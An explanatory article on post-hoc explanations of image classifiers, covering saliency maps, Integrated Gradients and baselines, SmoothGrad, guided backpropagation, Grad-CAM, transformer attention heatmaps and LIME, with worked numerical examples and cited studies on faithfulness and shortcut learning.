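# Saliency maps, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and global decision trees as explanations of image classifiers

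## What it means to explain an image classifier after training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "road sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules in training instead of having a programmer write them. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. The resulting classifier can be highly accurate even though its developers cannot tell what in a given picture led to the label. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to find this out for a trained model without changing the model. Researchers have developed many methods for this, including saliency maps, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and global decision trees.

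A classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons. If most of the dogs in the training pictures stand on grass, a program can do well by detecting grass. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in use, is called a shortcut. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, say a main reason to explain models is that developers need to verify that high measured accuracy does not come from artefacts in the data, especially in medicine and self-driving cars.

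### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the classifier as a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 800 by 600 pixels is therefore a list of 1.44 million numbers. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a university course on computer vision, shows the simplest way to get from such a list to a label, using a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For the class "cat" the classifier holds four weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0) and a constant, 1.1. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds everything up:

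11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8

This total is the class score for "cat". Another set of weights gives "dog" a much higher score of 437.9.

Class scores, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* and most of the technical literature also call logits, can take any value, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all classes k:

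P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k)

In a second example from the Stanford lecture, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The difference between score and probability matters for explanation. If the second score dropped to 3.2, the first class's probability would rise to about 0.50 although its own score had not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the score rather than the probability when they generated images typical of a class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also take the score as the quantity to explain.

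Real classifiers stack many such sums. In a neural network, each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a non-linear function, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, no more capable than the four-pixel classifier.

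Convolutional networks and vision transformers dominate the literature on explaining image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so a grid tuned to a vertical edge responds wherever the edge lies. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns and finally into class scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which updates the numbers for each patch using those of all the other patches, in proportions that depend on the image. The design affects which explanations are available. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) point out in *xAI-CV* that vision transformers lack convolutional layers, which rules out a popular group of heatmap methods that rely on those layers.

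The last piece of mathematics is the gradient of a class score, a list with one entry for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. For the four-pixel classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so adding 1 to the fourth pixel raises the cat score by 2.0 for any picture. In a deep network, the rates hold only close to the given image, because ReLU units switch on and off as the input changes. Software computes all the rates in a single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as in training.

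### Distinctions that sort the methods

Post-hoc methods contrast with models that are interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules a person can read directly. Some researchers hold that only models interpretable by design give trustworthy explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other. The paper is about language models, but its definitions also apply to images. Attention mechanisms in language models were considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this.

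A local explanation concerns one prediction on one image, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all images of a kind. Neither can replace the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that features that are important globally may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa. For example, wheels may matter a great deal to a car detector in general but not in a photograph where a hedge hides them.

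Methods also differ in the access they need. White-box access includes the weights and the internal activations (the outputs of the neurons for a given image). With black-box access, a user can only submit images and read the results. People who buy a classifier as an online service usually have only this kind of access.

Explanations also differ in the form of their output. An attribution is a number for how much a pixel or region contributed to one prediction, and a heatmap shows these numbers over the image. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, so that people can read the simple one instead. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) describes the trade-off between local and global surrogates. A local surrogate can stay simple and still match the original closely because it only has to do so in a small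 neighbourhood of inputs.

| Method | Scope | Access needed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Local | White-box | A number for each pixel |
| LIME | Local | Black-box | A surrogate, with its weights shown as attributions to regions |
| LRP | Local | White-box | A share of the class score for each pixel |
| Global decision tree | Global | Black-box | A surrogate in the form of branching rules |

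Some published classifications differ from this one. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists LRP as "model-agnostic", its term for a method that can explain any type of black-box model. Researchers have developed versions of LRP for several kinds of model, but each version uses the model's internal structure, so a user who has only inputs and outputs cannot run it.

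### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn, but does so by relying on the grass. A heatmap that highlights the dog would reassure most viewers. It would be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but not faithful, because it does not reflect what the model computed. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, which would look like an error in the heatmap even though the fault is in the model.

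Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

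An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the classifier reached its output.

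Training can improve a classifier's heatmaps much more than the behaviour they are supposed to describe. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added cues that correlated with the correct class, such as a coloured square in the top left corner. They then tried to stop classifiers from relying on the cues. One approach penalised the model during training when its heatmap extended beyond the clothing. This raised the share of the heatmap lying on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures with scrambled cues improved by at most 1.6 points. Another approach put no constraint on the heatmap and trained the model on copies of the pictures in which everything but the clothing was masked. Its average gain in accuracy on pictures with scrambled cues reached 4.8 points.

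As with the heatmap on the grass, some explanations of the untreated classifiers scored well on faithfulness (which Dembinsky and colleagues call "fidelity") because they marked the coloured square that the classifiers used. The pictures were small and artificial, and natural shortcuts are seldom so easy to separate from the object, but the same concern arises with real medical images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heatmap may highlight a lesion even though altering that region barely changes the prediction.

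Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the image and recording how the output changes.

Fidelity, a notion related to faithfulness, is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's on a stated set of images. High fidelity does not prove that a surrogate is faithful. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) come close to treating it as proof in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, where they write that a decision tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it. This inference depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models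 make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption can easily fail on a limited set of images. For example, a model that detects wolves and a model that detects snow will agree on every image in a set where all the wolves stand in snow and none of the other animals do.

### Four questions behind "why?"

A safety engineer who asks why a classifier labelled a patch of road "pedestrian" may have any of four things in mind:

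- Which pixels would change the score if someone nudged them slightly? Saliency maps measure this.
- Which regions does the score need? LIME estimates it by removing regions.
- How does the score divide among the pixels? LRP computes such a division, and Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for that purpose.
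- What rule does the model follow in general? A global decision tree offers an approximate one.

The four-pixel classifier shows that the local questions have different answers. The fourth pixel has the largest weight, so nudging it moves the cat score most. But that pixel is nearly black, with a value of 2, and contributes only 4.0 to the total, whereas the second pixel contributes −115.5. It is therefore correct to rank the fourth pixel first by the effect of a nudge and the second pixel first when dividing the total among the pixels.

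Removing a pixel also requires choosing a value to replace it, called the baseline. With a black baseline (0), removing the second pixel changes the score by 115.5 and removing the fourth changes it by 4.0, the same amounts as in the division. With a mid-grey baseline (128), the changes are 51.5 and 252, so the fourth pixel now has the larger effect.

The same gap appears in photographs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) discusses a picture of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, which a network classifies correctly. The score is sensitive to the flower pixels because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the rooster score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Dividing up the score gives weight to the red comb and wattle instead. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a car detector,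 where sensitivity concerns what makes an image "more/less a car" rather than what makes it a car.

Even a question narrowed in this way can leave the alternative unstated. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what such maps are for, and separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds without helping to distinguish a dog from a cat. For the patch of road, the evidence that separates a pedestrian from a cyclist may differ from what separates a pedestrian from an empty lane.

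Much of the disagreement between explanation methods is to be expected because they measure different quantities, though some may come from error or noise. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little until its user knows what they are.

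Simonyan and colleagues used "saliency map" for a heatmap computed from the gradient of the class score, but later authors use the term more broadly. Bodria and colleagues apply it to any map of what each pixel contributes to a prediction, while Nguyen and colleagues and Elisha and colleagues include methods that read internal activations or mask parts of the image. Readers who see that "saliency maps" failed a test therefore have to check which methods the researchers ran, since the result may not concern gradients at all. Below, "saliency map" refers only to the gradient-based kind, and "heatmap" refers to the others.

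## Saliency maps and the sensitivity of the class score

A saliency map shows which pixels would change the class score most if their values shifted slightly. Simonyan and colleagues computed such maps for deep convolutional networks in 2013. Most later gradient methods use the same calculation with a change meant to correct one of its defects.

### The gradient map

The method starts from a classifier that is a single weighted sum, like the four-pixel one:

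S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A large weight, positive or negative, means that the pixel has a strong influence on the score, so the sizes of the weights rank the pixels. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. Close to a particular image x₀, however, a weighted sum approximates the network. Its weights are the entries of the gradient at that image, and mathematicians call the approximation a first-order Taylor expansion:

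S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σ gᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at x₀

In a colour image, each pixel has three gradient entries. The map keeps the largest absolute value:

M(pixel) = max(|g red|, |g green|, |g blue|)

A pixel with the entries 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01 therefore gets 0.07. A single backward pass yields the whole map.

Taking absolute values of the gradients discards their sign, and so the direction of each pixel's effect. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this made maps of ordinary photographs clearer, and suggested that the sign depends on the surroundings. For example, the gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The sign is informative for white digits on black, where the object always has the same colour. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest. Unless the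 software caps these values (they suggest the 99th percentile), the map may come out almost entirely black. The same gradients can therefore produce quite different maps, depending on how the sign and the largest values are handled.

The maps do contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, although their network had been trained only on labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object positions. They had to add a colour-based segmentation step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

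### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score and not the probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. The gradient of the probability therefore mixes the classes:

∂P(c)/∂xᵢ = P(c) × [∂S(c)/∂xᵢ − Σ P(k) ∂S(k)/∂xᵢ]

The sum runs over all classes k, so a pixel can stand out in a probability map for "pedestrian" only because it affects the score for "cyclist". The gradient of the probability also shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.99, it is 0.0099 times the difference between the two score gradients.

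The score also has a drawback, because a map of it highlights pixels that raise the scores of all classes equally and so leave every probability unchanged. To correct for this, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommends subtracting the average weight across classes from each weight in the final layer. Among later methods, the original definition of Integrated Gradients uses an output between 0 and 1, while Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax, so their maps can differ partly because they explain different outputs.

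### What the gradient assumes, and where it fails

Besides white-box access, the gradient map requires a model that is differentiable almost everywhere. Networks with ReLUs meet this condition, since their slope is undefined only where a unit switches on or off. The output of a classifier made of yes/no rules stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and does not provide a useful map.

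There is also an assumption about what the numbers mean. People usually want to know whether the presence of a feature matters, whereas the gradient describes a tiny change in pixel values. The two come apart when a score saturates, that is, when more evidence no longer raises it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input and one ReLU:

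f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a version with two inputs, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). When a and b are both 1, both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves y at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time also misses the evidence. The same could happen with a photograph that shows both a zebra's stripes and its mane. If either feature is enough for a high score, removing only one would not change the score, and the saliency map can be faintest over the stripes and mane even though they provide the most evidence.

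### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The gradient also takes no account of how bright a pixel is, only of how much a change would matter. Multiplying the two gives a different attribution:

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For the four-pixel classifier, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each pixel's term in the sum. For a deep network, Shrikumar and colleagues describe this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

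This sets a baseline of zero, even if nobody chose it deliberately. If zero encodes black, black pixels always get an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the training average from their network's input images, so zero there stands for the average colour, and pixels of that colour would get an attribution of zero instead.

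Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. The multiplication also does not fix saturation, because the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero.

### Integrated Gradients

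Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The user picks a baseline image x′, often plain black. The method then fades the photograph in from the baseline along a straight line, averages the gradient over the way, and multiplies the average by each pixel's distance from the baseline:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance between baseline and input, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. In the two-input example, with a baseline of zero, each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

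In both cases the attributions add up to the change in the output. This holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness also provides a check on the computation. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. If the total is further off, the user adds steps. Each step requires a backward pass, while the gradient map requires only one in total.

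The attributions divide up the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. If the baseline's output is close to zero, they can be read as dividing up the image's output itself. A black image usually gives an output close to zero when the output is the probability of one class among a thousand. A class score can take any value on a black image, so anyone explaining a score has to check that the baseline's score is close to zero before reading the attributions this way.

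Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients with axioms, or properties that they think any attribution should have. For example, two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should receive equal attributions. They prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, only the one that uses a straight line always satisfies this. Sarpong and Commey accept the mathematics but note that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example in which reasonable methods differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the first input, while an older method from economics, which averages over many paths, assigns half to each. They call the choice between these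 answers "somewhat subjective".

### Choosing a baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) means that a pixel identical to the baseline gets an attribution of zero, regardless of the gradients along the path. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls this "baseline blindness" in dark regions when the baseline is black. In a night-time photograph of a pedestrian in black clothes, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would leave the clothes almost unmarked even if the classifier depended on them. A safety engineer might then wrongly conclude that the classifier had not used the person's body.

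Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero output is not enough on its own, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and traces of the microscope would then appear in the attributions. They favour a black image for object recognition, partly because it gives cleaner edges, but acknowledge that random noise also meets both conditions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the choice as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what you want to measure differences against and, in some cases, comparing several baselines.

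The choice of baseline can change results considerably. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 photographs with a common convolutional network. On DiffID, a measure where higher is better, standard Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Scores for the paper's proposed variant, which follows a different path from baseline to photograph, varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

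Another remedy is to average over many baselines. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* draws images of random noise, computes Integrated Gradients from each and takes the mean, so no single colour serves as the baseline. But this may not remove the blind spot completely. For a classifier that is a single weighted sum, averaging over the noise gives the same result as using the noise's average colour, mid-grey, as the baseline, so mid-grey pixels would get an attribution of zero.

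### Noise in the map

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over regions that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The scattered pixels may really matter to the network, making the speckle faithful, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply from one image to the next that its value for any single image means little. To examine the second explanation, they gradually added a very small amount of random noise to a photograph. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed substantially.

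Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of several copies of an image, each with random noise added. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 samples brought little visible improvement. The same averaging works with other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients.

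Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They judged the maps by eye and had no record of what the network used, so this is evidence only of plausibility. They present their explanation of why smoothing works as a conjecture. SmoothGrad's noise has a σ of 10–20%, or about 25 to 50 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which is far more than the imperceptible change in their demonstration. SmoothGrad therefore describes the network's average sensitivity over a set of visibly grainy images, which may differ from its sensitivity at the original photograph.

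Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures by changing the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive, and stops there otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a second condition:

signal passed back = signal received, if the unit's input > 0 and the signal received > 0; otherwise 0

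Suppose that a class score is 3a − 2b, where a and b are the outputs of two active ReLUs. Guided backpropagation passes back the signal of 3 at a but discards the signal of −2 at b. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to block signals from units that lower the activation they were visualising, and doing so made their pictures much crisper. They acknowledge that the result is an "imputed" gradient, not a true one.

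Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it can miss evidence against a class. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje show that it does not prevent saturation either. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found a more serious problem with using guided backpropagation to explain a classification. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost the same. Both maps outlined both animals in detail, so they could not explain why the network chose one label over the other.

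### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM gives up detail to obtain a map that depends on the class. It follows the gradient back only to a convolutional layer, normally the last one, rather than all the way to the pixels. That layer produces many feature maps, also called channels. Each is a small grid showing how strongly the layer responds to one learned pattern in each part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer as a compromise, because it responds to complex patterns such as parts of objects but still records roughly where they are.

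The calculation has two formulas. The first gives each channel k a weight for class c, by averaging the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in the channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i,j)

The second adds up the channels Aₖ with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap(i,j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

Take a layer with two channels, each a 2-by-2 grid. The table gives invented activations and gradients of the "dog" score.

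| Position | Activation, channel 1 | Gradient, channel 1 | Activation, channel 2 | Gradient, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.2 |

1. Average the gradients in each channel. Channel 1 gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5, and channel 2 gets (−0.1 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 4 = −0.25.
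2. Multiply the activations by these weights and add the channels. The top left gives 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2. The top right gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the bottom left 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the bottom right 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
3. Replace negative totals with zero. The heatmap is 2 and 0.75 in the top row, and 0 and 0 in the bottom row.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, blending between neighbouring values.

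The "dog" heatmap is brightest at the top of the image. If the weights for "cat" were −0.25 and 0.5, the same activations would give 0 and 0 in the top row, and 1 and 1.75 in the bottom row. The maps differ only because each class has its own weights.

The averaging in step 1 loses information. The gradient of channel 1 is 0.8 in the top left and 0.2 in the bottom left, but Grad-CAM uses 0.5 for both. Step 3 removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because maps made without it sometimes highlighted other objects. The map is also coarse. In the networks they used, the last convolutional layer is a 14 by 14 grid, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, an area that might contain a whole distant pedestrian.

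Grad-CAM locates objects somewhat better than the plain gradient. On a standard test with one guess per image, boxes drawn from its heatmaps were wrong 56.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from gradient maps of the same network. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the class "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. But this detail comes from guided backpropagation, so it has that method's weaknesses.

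*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, compares Grad-CAM with the gradient map in a small experiment where the position of a shortcut is known. The experiment used a network trained to tell cats from cars, with a white square added to the top left corner of every car picture. The network was right on 98% of test pictures with the square and 63% of those without. On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the map fell inside it 96% of the time for the gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. For a network trained without the square, the brightest point never fell there with either method.

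On pictures without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. Birchfield takes this as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more reliable detector of shortcuts. Grad-CAM does help an engineer discover that the network depends on that corner. But its heatmap is easy to misread as an explanation of a single picture, because the corner contains no square and the heatmap doesn't show what is missing.

### Vision transformers

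A vision transformer is differentiable, so the gradient map, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all work on it without modification. Guided backpropagation does not apply directly, because most vision transformers use a smoother function in place of ReLU. Grad-CAM needs adapting because a vision transformer has no final convolutional layer.

Researchers have turned instead to the attention weights, the proportions in which each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch influences the output. It needs no gradients and produces the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about. Using one heatmap for every class was acceptable in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) because each photograph contained a single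 labelled bird. In a street scene, rollout could not separate the evidence for a pedestrian from the evidence for a cyclist. Kibria and Lafond therefore also used a gradient-weighted version, which combines the attention weights with the gradient of the class score with respect to them, much as Grad-CAM does with feature maps.

Both versions gave one value per patch on a 14 by 14 grid, so a transformer heatmap can be as coarse as Grad-CAM's. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) add that information also passes through a transformer by routes other than attention, which attention-based heatmaps may neglect. They also warn that methods relying on local gradients can favour edges and textures. They instead train a second network to output a full-resolution heatmap, with a few optional backward passes through the classifier to refine it for a particular image.

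### Gradient methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Integrated Gradients remains common in recent research. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses it to trace concepts inside vision models back to pixels, with a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps, close to the original recommendation. *No Masks Needed* (2025) applies it to medical images and adds noise, as SmoothGrad does. It rejected Grad-CAM because, in preliminary experiments, the coarse heatmaps located fine structures much less well.

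Grad-CAM and the plain gradient map are still standard teaching material, as in Birchfield's textbook. Gradient-weighted attention methods extend the idea of Grad-CAM to transformers. Much of the newer work on Integrated Gradients concerns the baseline and the path. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates each attribution into its two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. This can help a user distinguish a pixel the network is insensitive to from one that merely resembles the baseline.

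## LIME and the removal of image regions

LIME covers parts of a photograph in many random combinations, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each part contributes.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the simple model g that minimises the sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)], over all g in G

Here f is the classifier, x is the image and G is a family of simple models, such as linear models or small decision trees. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For images they use a linear model with one weight per region, and

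L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy of the image, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which regions the copy keeps. The factor πₓ(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Ω limits the number of regions with a non-zero weight, to ten in the paper's main image example.

In that example, a network's top three labels for a picture were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME fits a separate model for each class. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which suggested why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

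### The algorithm for images

The official software package differs from the 2016 paper in several details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out its default procedure:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. It produced about 60 superpixels per photograph in their tests.
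2. Prepare a replacement for each superpixel, by default a flat patch of its own mean colour.
3. Make 1,000 altered copies of the photograph. In each copy, keep or replace every superpixel with probability 1/2.
4. Run the classifier on all the copies and record its output for the class in question.
5. Give each copy a weight π that depends on how much of the original it keeps.
6. Fit a linear model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖², where yᵢ is the output for copy i, zᵢ is its list of ones and zeros, and λ is 1.
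7. Highlight the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

If a copy has a fraction t of its superpixels replaced, its weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν, also called the kernel width, is 0.25 by default. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels replaced gets a weight of 0.98, one with half replaced gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths replaced gets 0.02.

According to the documentation of the official LIME package, the classifier must return probabilities. A default explanation therefore concerns the probability of a class, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. The default display highlights five regions that count toward the class, however small their coefficients, and leaves out the regions that count against it.

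"Local" has a loose meaning here. With 60 superpixels and a fair coin for each, most copies keep between 22 and 38 of them, and only about one in 15,000 keeps three quarters or more. The linear model is therefore fitted almost entirely to photographs with about half their regions painted over. The 2016 paper instead first drew the number of regions to keep, with every number equally likely, so lightly altered copies were common.

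### What the method assumes

Black-box access is enough, and the classifier need not be differentiable. In exchange, LIME depends on three assumptions about the image and the model.

LIME assumes that superpixels are meaningful units. An algorithm that groups pixels by colour may put half a pedestrian's coat in the same region as the wall behind it, and LIME then cannot separate the two.

LIME also assumes that the classifier gives meaningful outputs for the altered copies, even though they look unlike anything in its training data. In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves describes an example from earlier work by Agarwal and Nguyen. When they used roughly rectangular superpixels and a grey fill, the top prediction for about 20.5% of the altered copies was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. A photograph with squares replaced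 by grey looks like an unfinished jigsaw. In such cases, a region's coefficient partly reflects how much the fill resembles a puzzle.

A dishonest developer could exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes an attack in which a classifier keeps making biased predictions on real data while its explanations look harmless.

LIME assumes that the classifier is roughly additive over the regions, meaning that each region adds about the same amount to the output whichever others are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The LIME package returns such a measure, R², which is the share of the variation in those outputs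 that the linear model accounts for.

### What the coefficients converge to

Because the copies are random, so are the coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that they settle around a fixed limit as the number of copies grows, and they give a formula for it. The general formula is complicated, but it simplifies when the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally:

βⱼ = 2 × (E[f | region j present] − E[f])

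E[f] is the mean output over all altered copies, and the other term is the mean over the copies that keep region j. Half the copies keep the region, so this equals the mean output with the region minus the mean output without it.

They apply the theory to a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across p superpixels and the fill is black. All p must be present for the detector to respond, which happens in 1/2ᵖ of the copies, or in 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ of those that keep a given one of them. The formula then gives

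βⱼ = 2 × (1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹

for each superpixel that touches the shape, and 0 for the rest. With the shape inside one superpixel, the coefficient is 1. With two superpixels it is 0.5 each, and with six it is about 0.03 each. Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on handwritten digits, using 1,000 copies and five runs, and the coefficients came out close to the predicted values.

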